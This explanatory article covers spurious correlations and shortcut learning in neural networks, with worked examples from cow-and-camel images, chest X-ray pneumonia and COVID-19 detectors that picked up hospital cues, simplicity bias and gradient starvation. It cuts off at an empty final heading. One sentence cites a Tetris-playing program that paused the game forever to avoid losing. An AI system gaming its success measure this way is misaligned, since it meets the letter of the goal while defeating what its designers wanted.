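# Where deep learning fails to generalise robustly: spurious regularities and the data hunger of neural networks

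## Generalisation, spurious features and sample efficiency

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained system to handle examples that were not in its training data. Deep neural networks, the technique behind image recognition and language models, generalise well when new examples resemble the training data. They often do much worse when conditions change, such as when an X-ray reading program is used in a different hospital or a driverless car in a different city. They also tend to need far more data than a person to learn the same skill. What a network learns from a limited set of examples explains both weaknesses.

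### Training and testing

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. In image recognition the input is the pixel values of a picture and the output is a score for each possible label. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in pictures that people have already labelled and computes a loss for each one, a number that is large when the network gave the right label a low score. Calculus then shows which small change to each weight would lower the average loss. The program makes that change, takes the next batch of pictures and repeats the process many thousands of times. This is gradient descent. With θ for the weights, f for the network, and n pictures x with labels y, it looks for weights that make this average small:

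L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The formula contains the right answers and nothing about how the network should reach them.

A large network can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so developers set aside a random part of the data before training and test the network on it. A network that has only memorised its training examples does badly on this test. Because the split is random, the held-out examples also come from the training distribution, the population of examples that supplied the training data.

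That makes held-out testing a good check against memorising, but not against reliance on quirks that the training and test pictures share. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, pointed out that developers shuffle data that is not naturally shuffled. Their example is MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers evenly between training and test sets. This discarded information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

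The data a system receives in use has not been shuffled together with its training data, so the two distributions can differ. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. Accuracy on data from a different population than the training data is called out-of-distribution accuracy, and it can be far below accuracy on the held-out set.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose someone collects 500 photographs of cows, 95 per cent of them standing on grass, and 500 of camels, 95 per cent of them standing on sand. The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that it determines the right answer in every relevant setting. The background is a spurious feature, because it matches the right answer in most of these photographs but need not do so elsewhere. On a held-out set of the same make-up, a rule that uses the background would get about 95 per cent right, while a rule that uses shape would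 get only about 90 per cent, because some of the animals are far away or half hidden. On 100 photographs of cows on a beach, the background rule would label every cow a camel, while the shape rule would still get about 90 right if the animals were equally visible.

| Rule | Correct on the usual test (of 1,000) | Correct on beach cows (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grass means cow, sand means camel | 950 | 0 |
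| Go by the animal's shape | 900 | 90 |

Using both cues does not help much. If the errors of the two rules are independent, an animal that looks like a camel but stands on grass is a cow about two times in three (0.95 × 0.10 against 0.05 × 0.90). Following the background gives the lowest average error when the cues disagree, so the best combination of the two yes-or-no cues gives exactly the same answers as the background rule and fails on the beach in the same way.

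In an easier version of the task, every cow stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and every animal's shape is clearly visible. A rule based on shape and a rule based on background then both classify every image correctly, in training and on the held-out set, so their error rates give no reason to prefer either. A million more photographs from the same source would not change this, but a few photographs of cows on sand would. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. Ordinary networks are often biased towards the background, because gradient descent tends to settle on the easier cue. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) stresses that standard training relies on spurious features even in tasks where the core feature fully predicts the label.

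The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment about a network that sorts cows from camels, and later papers retold the thought experiment as fact. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, wrongly reports that Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on cows and camels.

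The researchers trained a network to recognise wild animals in pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by movement. It got 19 per cent of images wrong at sites that had supplied training pictures, and 41 per cent wrong at new sites in the same region with the same species. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8 and 20 per cent. A new site still more than doubled the error, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites.

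### Clever Hans and shortcut learning

The problem is older than computers. In the early 1900s a Berlin horse called Hans seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this by changing one condition at a time, as he described in *Clever Hans*. When he showed Hans cards with numbers on them, 98 per cent of the answers were right if the questioner knew the number, and 8 per cent if nobody present knew it. When he fitted Hans with large blinders, the horse got 89 per cent right if he could see the questioner and 6 per cent if he could not.

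Pfungst eventually noticed that the questioner unknowingly jerked their head up very slightly when the taps reached the expected number, and that Hans stopped at this cue. Pfungst could also control the tapping by making the movement on purpose. At ordinary exhibitions the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, so holding more of them would never have shown whether Hans was doing arithmetic or watching people.

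Machine learning researchers have borrowed the horse's name, as in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of spurious correlations. The more usual term, "shortcut", comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many apparently separate failures of deep learning are the same failure. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on standard tests by using spurious features but fails under distribution shift.

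Their classification of decision rules starts with every possible rule for getting from a picture to a label and narrows the set with three tests. The first removes rules that fail on the training data. The second removes rules that fail on held-out data from the same source, which have overfitted, meaning that they fit accidents of the training examples. The third, which ordinary testing omits, uses systematically different data. The rules that fail at this point are shortcuts, and the intended rule is among those that pass.

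Geirhos and colleagues showed this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. A simple three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned this shortcut. Architecture is thus one source of inductive bias, and the article also lists the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method.

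Geirhos and colleagues arguably group too many kinds of failure together. They count a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing alongside a network that fails to recognise a cow on a beach. The Tetris program did well by a badly chosen measure of success, which is a different fault from failing in a new setting and needs a different repair. The practical advice from Geirhos and colleagues holds up better. They recommend checking whether a shortcut would explain a network's score before crediting it with a high-level ability.

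### When is a correlation spurious?

Calling the grass spurious may seem unfair, because cows do stand in fields and a sensible viewer would use that. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) trained networks on the backgrounds of photographs with the objects removed. The networks were better than people by a wide margin at naming the missing object, but people did better when given the object alone.

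People also use context to recognise objects. In *Learning Scene Gist with Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Object Recognition* (2018), viewers named objects correctly 51.4 per cent of the time with minimal surroundings and 68.5 per cent with the full scene. Odd surroundings can also mislead people. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) found that viewers did worse on small objects that defied gravity and appeared among things they are rarely seen with than on the same kind of object shown without context. Geirhos and colleagues accept that people use context, but say that people cope much better than neural networks when it is missing.

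In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, which can be tested by changing one thing and seeing whether the other changes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the review "the pizza was amazing" in a world where reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, so only "pizza" is spurious. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) applies the same test to images, where adding a dog's face changes the correct label but adding grass does not.

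Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if it held in past data but should not be relied on to hold the same way in future. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) formalises this by defining a feature X as stable with respect to a label Y if the probability of Y given X is the same in every environment, such as a country, hospital or camera. Suppose cows stand on grass, and camels on sand, 80 per cent of the time in one country and 90 per cent in another. If both animals are equally common, grass means "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. We can measure that difference without any theory of causes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the approach to text, notes that its success depends on the spurious link varying across the training environments.

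The two definitions often agree, as in a small example from Arjovsky and colleagues. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. If you predict Y from X₁ alone, the best coefficient is 1 whatever σ² is. If you predict it from both, the best coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. With σ² = 10, that is 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect; with σ² = 20, it is 0.05 and 0.95. The predictor with the lowest average error therefore puts almost all its weight on X₂. Its coefficients change with the environment, and it fails when something other than Y sets X₂.

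A correlation can be spurious under the causal definition but not under the stability definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (first posted in 2024), Bell and Wang give the example of the tidal range and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon. Lighting up the night would not move the sea, so the correlation is not causal, but it is stable, and a model could predict tides from it fairly well. A stability test would also accept less desirable correlations. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) observes that camera artefacts or labelling conventions can persist across every available dataset and predict the labels well, with no connection to the thing of interest.

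Eisenstein offers a partial reconciliation. A change of setting usually alters only a few parts of a causal system, and frequencies shift more easily than meanings. For example, reviewers' taste in pizza may differ between websites, while "amazing" remains praise. Non-causal correlations are therefore more likely to fail in a new setting, though identifying them requires knowledge of the subject.

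A much stricter proposal treats every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because negation or sarcasm can reverse the meaning of any word. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that the same argument applies to pairs of words, then triples, and that a dataset balanced for every combination would leave a model nothing to learn. Such balancing would also remove useful defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy when they receive a gift.

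Few researchers use the causal definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that researchers judged correlations by their causes in only 4 per cent of them. They used generalisation in 44 per cent, relevance to the task in 36 per cent, harm in 28 per cent and likeness to human judgement in 18 per cent (a paper could count more than once). Bell and Wang add that no correlation holds in every conceivable distribution, so a demand for generalisation means little unless someone specifies the distributions it covers. This seems right, and it applies to the stability definition of a spurious feature given above. Grass is a good cue for a camera that will only ever watch one pasture, but a bad one for an app that people take to the beach.

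### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and it depends a good deal on inductive bias. A learner biased towards shape could tell cows from camels after a few photographs, whereas one without that bias needs to see enough cows on sand to rule out the background. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar contrast between architectures. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that suit images, while transformers, the design behind most language models, have fewer and need more data.

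The amount of training data a network needs also depends on the test. In the camera-trap study, Beery and colleagues estimated that, even under the most favourable conditions, a model needs about twenty times as many training examples to reach the same error rate at a new location as at one it was trained on.

Comparisons between people and machines often mix up three quantities. The first is the data a system needs to learn a skill from scratch, counting everything that has shaped its weights since they were random. The second is the data needed to add one skill to a system after pretraining, the broad first phase of training that comes before a network is adapted to particular tasks. The third is the number of examples needed in context. A language model can often learn a task from material in its input, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

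The camera-trap network shows how easily the counts get confused. The researchers used 13,553 images to train it to recognise 15 kinds of animal, but they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The figure covers only the data used to add a skill, and a count from scratch would have to include ImageNet. Similarly, a language model that uses a made-up word correctly after three examples in its input has needed those examples on top of all the text in its pretraining.

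People's earlier learning has to be counted in the same way. An adult who can recognise an okapi after seeing one picture has had decades of practice at seeing, so the fair comparison is with a pretrained network that learns one more animal. Counting one learner's whole history but only the other's latest examples makes the first look inefficient, as when everything a network has ever processed is compared with the adult's single picture, or a child's whole upbringing with three examples in a prompt.

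## Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Pneumonia usually appears on a chest X-ray as a pale patch where fluid has replaced the air in part of a lung. By 2018 researchers had trained networks to detect it, but had tested them on new images from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems to test whether such networks also worked on images from other hospitals. As far as they knew, they were the first to check this.

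| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The Mount Sinai rate is so high partly because most of its images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too ill to go to the radiology department. Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Labelling also raised the Mount Sinai rate, because the software that labelled its images from radiology reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

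The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, counting a tie as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
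|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained only on Mount Sinai or only on NIH images did clearly worse on images from the other hospital. Their results at Indiana were not significantly below those at their own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a real drop could have gone unnoticed. Oddly, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

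### How knowing the hospital raises the score

The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the rates in the first table, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia and 5,519 were negative, compared with 265 and 21,797 of the NIH images. So 92 per cent of the positive images came from Mount Sinai, and 80 per cent of the negative ones came from NIH.

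A rule could ignore the lungs and score every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Its AUC would then depend only on which hospital each image in a random pair came from.

| Positive image from | Negative image from | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Always |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | Tie, counts as half |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | Tie, counts as half |
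| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Never |

The AUC is 0.731 + ½ × (0.185 + 0.067), or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861. The rule uses no information about the lungs, yet it scores higher than either single-hospital network does on X-rays from its own hospital.

The same table accounts for the 0.931. Suppose a network ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and, within each hospital, ranks X-rays as accurately as the jointly trained network did. Its AUC would be 0.731 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733, which is 0.929. The high pooled score is therefore what one would expect from a network that is mediocre at detecting pneumonia but can tell the hospitals apart, an ability that doesn't help a doctor whose patients are all at Mount Sinai.

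The jointly trained network's drop from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana is large mainly because its pooled score was inflated. It had the highest score of the three networks at Indiana, though with so few cases the ranking is uncertain.

### Did the network use the hospital?

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images, 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images and 95.6 per cent of Indiana images. Some of the evidence was easy to see, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. But covering the tokens would not have removed the cue, because when the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 patches, an average of 36 patches were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

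A network's ability to identify the hospital from an image does not prove that a pneumonia detector relies on that information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, draws the same distinction. To test for such reliance, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every sample, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

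| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on pooled test | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did equally well at home and in Indiana. The more the rates differed, the better it did at home and the worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but the gap between home and Indiana was statistically significant in all four unequal samples. This is the best evidence in the study, because the amount of data and the overall amount of disease were the same in every sample.

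### COVID-19 detectors and mismatched sources

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version of the problem. Early in 2020 there were few X-rays of infected patients, so developers collected them from wherever they could and took X-rays of uninfected people from older collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset by combining 408 images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, with the 112,120 NIH images, which served as negatives. If every positive comes from one source and every negative from another, a network can get an AUC of 1 just by recognising the source.

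DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second dataset from Valencia in Spain, where the positive and negative images came from the same region but from separate collections. Their networks, trained on either dataset, had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on the other. The gap remained when they used simpler networks, and when they counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

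To find the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how strongly it affects the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left-right markers, the image corners or the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. With the new marker, the network's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

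At least one cue remained useful at the new hospitals. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that learned to use position in one could still benefit from it in the other. Even the 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the networks detected disease. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports better results at an outside hospital after training a pneumonia detector to ignore the direction of the X-ray beam, but this method requires knowing the cue in advance.

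How people assemble a dataset affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to test whether image sharpness or contrast alone reveals the label. The networks detected both cues in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The professionals' datasets could still contain other cues, as DeGrave and colleagues' results from Valencia suggest.

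### The chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained to detect the condition in the NIH images. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains were present in 80 per cent of the positive test images, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network was worst at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal.

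A radiologist discovered this by looking through the network's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers also tried an automatic method, which grouped the positive images by the network's internal features and compared the groups' error rates, though someone still had to look at the groups to see how they differed. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the images in the high-error group and 84 per cent of those in the low-error group.

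Testing at another hospital might not have revealed the problem, because hospitals everywhere treat the condition with drains. The relevant shift is from treated to untreated patients, which can happen within one hospital. Reliance on drains can also look like sex bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of a performance gap between men and women to differences in how often they had drains. With drains balanced, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

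Newer systems do not always show such a large effect. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier built on MedCLIP, a network pretrained on X-rays and medical reports, and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, software had supplied the drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and when the researchers inspected five images, three that the software had marked as drain-free contained a drain. Because the labels were this poor, the small gap is weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

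### What image highlighting can and cannot show

Saliency maps helped DeGrave and colleagues because anyone who knows what pneumonia looks like would be suspicious of a highlighted corner marker. A highlighted lung is much harder to interpret, since the network may have responded to disease there or to a particular scanner's contrast setting, which affects the whole image. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) similarly concluded that a highlight on an irrelevant area of a skin image is a reason to ignore the prediction, but a highlight on the lesion does not justify trusting it.

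Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on networks with faults they had planted. In one case they pasted a hospital's initials onto hand X-rays of the youngest patients, so that the network learned to associate the initials with that age group. Methods that highlight parts of the image could pick out the initials when the researchers knew to test images containing them. These methods did worse when the planted cue was a blurred background, and sometimes wrongly indicated that a sound network relied on the planted cue. In a study with 200 participants, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped people detect a faulty network unless someone had told them what to look for.

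In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reported that explanations do contain measurable information about unknown cues. Both findings can be true, because a statistical test can extract information that a person looking at coloured maps may not see. It is safer to use a map to suggest a cue and then test that cue by changing the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

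### Cameras, scanners and edited X-rays

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of cue in ordinary photographs. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, they examined 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They covered 95 per cent of each photograph to hide what it showed, and trained a simple classifier to guess the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's output. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 per cent of the time. The classifier was right more than 20 per cent of the time with every encoder trained to match images to captions, and more than 30 per cent of the time with some of them.

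Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, looked for the reason. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so camera settings help to predict the subject. The researchers then strengthened such a link artificially, much as Zech and colleagues had done with pneumonia rates, by giving each category of picture its own image compression setting and varying how often the pictures followed it. The stronger the link, the more the compression setting interfered with the network's ability to recognise objects. Blurring images, changing their colours and removing colour during training reduced the effect.

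Medical encoders also capture where an image came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared which chest X-rays different encoders represent as similar. Agreement between encoders depended more on the source dataset and the angle of view than on the diseases present.

Another new method edits the disease instead of the background. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add a chosen condition to a real, normal chest X-ray while leaving the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. A radiologist and a trainee judged 93 per cent of 800 edited images realistic. The researchers then gave the edited images to four existing networks. Adding only a lung mass should not change the score for a hernia, but all four networks changed their scores for conditions that the researchers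 had not asked the generator to add. With Ark+, the network least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the other conditions' scores by 20 to 58 percentile points. The networks seem to have learned that a patient with one visible illness probably has others.

Part of that rise may be legitimate. The generator also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50 per cent of images for most of the other conditions, so a network that reported an enlarged heart could be right. Training on a mixture of real and edited images improved the AUC for five of six conditions on outside data. However, the retrained network had a milder, opposite fault. It tended to underestimate a second condition when one was already present, because each edited image had only one added condition.

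### Systems that held up elsewhere

Poor results at new hospitals are common but not inevitable. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covers six studies published between 2022 and 2025. A network that distinguished COVID-19, influenza and normal lungs on CT scans had an AUC of 0.91 internally and 0.90 externally. A commercial system for prostate cancer fell from 0.95 internally to 0.91 externally. A network for multiple sclerosis lesions fell from 0.95 to 0.933 when its training included artificially generated images, but its external AUC was only 0.836 without them. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a model that detects a bowel obstruction in children was trained on data from two hospitals and scored 0.853 and 0.867 at two others.

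These results count against any claim that medical networks only learn to recognise their hospitals, but they do not rule out reliance on cues that hospitals share, such as the drain. An average can also hide poor performance on particular conditions. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* reports an outside test in which one system's AUC ranged from 0.96 for a collapsed lung to 0.81 for atelectasis, a partial loss of air from the lung. At the chosen threshold, the system missed 45 per cent of the atelectasis cases.

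### Are disease rates legitimate evidence?

There is a good case for letting a detector take account of which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose a certain pale patch is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Finding the patch raises the probability of pneumonia to 72 per cent at Mount Sinai, where the rate is 34.2 per cent, but only to 6 per cent at the NIH, where the rate is 1.2 per cent. A doctor who gave both patients the same diagnosis would be ignoring relevant evidence. DeGrave similarly conceded to the Allen School (2021), his university's computer science department, that inferring COVID-19 partly from a patient's age is "not wrong per se", but he said doctors do not expect an X-ray reader to do it and cannot see that it has. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that removing such information can also have drawbacks,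 because the hospital or scanner may reflect real differences in how ill patients are.

The argument supports less than it may seem to. A hospital-wide rate is the same for every patient there, so it can help to set the probabilities but not to rank one patient above another. Rates do differ between departments. At Mount Sinai, 41.1 per cent of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, against 32.8 per cent of those from the emergency department, and a network told the two apart every time in a test on 6,254 images. But the doctor already knows which department the patient is in, and may count that fact twice if the network's score also reflects it. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, so the cue would mislead if the hospital moved the scanners around. A chest drain is excellent evidence of a pneumothorax, but because it is a treatment, it cannot help to find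 an untreated one.

A hospital therefore needs to test a system on its own patients, at the point in their care where doctors would use it. A collapsed-lung detector, for example, should be tested on patients who do not yet have a chest drain. The hospital should report results separately for each department, scanner and condition, because pooling groups with different disease rates can inflate the AUC, as the pneumonia study showed. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, likewise recommends reporting results from each site as well as pooled averages.

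The AUC alone does not show how many alarms will be false. Zech and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set so that the jointly trained network would catch 95 per cent of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 49 per cent of the images it flagged showed pneumonia, compared with 1.5 per cent at NIH, where it flagged about three quarters of the images without pneumonia.

The result of one local test may not hold over time either. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 detector on patients from one institution and got an AUC of 0.76. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

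## Stacked digits and photographs: why the easier cue is learned

The pneumonia networks could use signs of disease or signs of which hospital took the X-ray, and they relied heavily on the hospital signs. It is hard to find out why from X-rays, because nobody can list every cue in them or say how hard each one is to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) therefore made images with two known cues, one easy to learn and one hard.

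Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST at the top and a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of object pictures, at the bottom. The digit is always a zero and the photograph a car in one class, and a one and a truck in the other. Either half is enough to identify the class, but the photograph is harder to classify. One of the networks in the study got 95.4 per cent right when trained on the photographs alone.

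The researchers trained four image networks on 50,000 of these images. They then scrambled each test image one half at a time, replacing that half with the same half of another image picked at random.

| Test images | AUC of the four networks |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 |
| Photographs scrambled | 1.00 |
| Digits scrambled | 0.50 to 0.53 |

This AUC comes from a different curve than the one for the pneumonia networks, but 0.5 still means guessing and 1 means perfect. Scrambling the photographs did not change the networks' confidence either. The results were much the same with other digits, and with aeroplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

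As in the easier version of the cow and camel task, both rules fit every training image, so which rule the network learns depends on inductive bias. Standard training tends to find simple rules even when more complex ones would work just as well, which researchers call simplicity bias.

### Bigger networks and longer training

All four networks, including one with 121 layers, ignored the photographs. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of network size more thoroughly on artificial data, in which each example is a list of numbers. One number is easy to use because a single threshold separates the classes, while each of the others needs several thresholds because the classes lie in alternating bands. A network with 2,000 hidden units used only the easy number, even when there were 249 hard ones. When the researchers removed the easy number, networks learned the hard ones perfectly from the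 same amount of data, so they had enough capacity and examples to use them.

The evidence on longer training is less complete. On the stacked images, each run ended after 500 passes through the data, or earlier if the training loss fell below 0.01. On the artificial data, the researchers allowed up to 10 million updates, with the same early stop, and tried 180 combinations of training settings. They also made the easy number unreliable, so that the best rule based on it was right 95 per cent of the time, while a rule based on any one hard number could still be right every time. The best networks ignored the hard numbers and got about 95 per cent of new examples right. They would have got about 100 per cent right without the easy number, so here simplicity bias lowered accuracy even on the training distribution.

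Combining up to ten networks did not help in a noisier version of this test. The networks all relied on the same cue and made the same mistakes.

### How an easy cue weakens the learning signal

Gradient descent learns mostly from examples that the network does not yet classify confidently. To see this, write the label y as +1 or −1 and let the sign of the network's output f(x) be its prediction. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and large when the network is also confident. The logistic loss, a standard loss for two classes, is

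loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The slope of this loss with respect to m is −1/(1 + eᵐ). By the chain rule, an example pushes the network's weights θ in the direction y·∂f/∂θ, with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ).

| Margin m | Strength 1/(1 + eᵐ) | Reduction since m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | none |
| 1 | 0.269 | 1.9-fold |
| 2 | 0.119 | 4.2-fold |
| 4 | 0.018 | 28-fold |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 202-fold |

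Suppose the network learns the digits first, and they bring the margin on a typical image to 4. The photograph is still as good evidence as before, but the image has little error left to correct, so it contributes 28 times less to learning the photograph than it did at the start.

A small calculation shows that the effect can last throughout training. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the output be f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the easy cue is x₁ = 4y and the hard cue is x₂ = y. Both cues predict the label perfectly, but the easy one is four times as strong. Start both weights at zero and train them on the logistic loss by gradient descent with small steps. Then w₁ grows at the rate 4/(1 + eᵐ) and w₂ at the rate 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m = yf is the margin, so w₁ always equals 4w₂. The margin is 4w₁ + w₂, or 17w₂, and the easy cue supplies 16/17 of it. If the two cues later point to different labels at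 these same strengths, the model predicts the label given by the easy cue.

On its own, the hard cue would reach a margin of 4 after 57.6 units of training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). With the easy cue present, the hard cue contributes only 0.4 to the margin in the same time. It would take about 10²⁸ units to contribute 4, so extra training on the same data would not help in practice.

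*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined it formally. One feature starves a second if strengthening the first lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. The 2020 paper proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and overlap slightly across the training examples. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

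They also demonstrated it with a two-layer network that sorted points on a plane into two classes. At first no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, another optimiser and several common methods for preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

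If large margins are the cause, keeping them small should help. The researchers added a penalty on the square of the network's output and tested it on coloured digits. The colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of training images, but in only 10 per cent of test images. A network trained without the penalty got 23.7 per cent of the test images right, and one trained with it got 68.4 per cent. A network trained on grey digits got 73.0 per cent.

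The network with the penalty still learned the colour but also learned the shape, as the explanation predicts. However, the researchers used the test conditions to choose the size of the penalty, so someone who did not know what shift to expect would probably do worse.

### A proof for a small network

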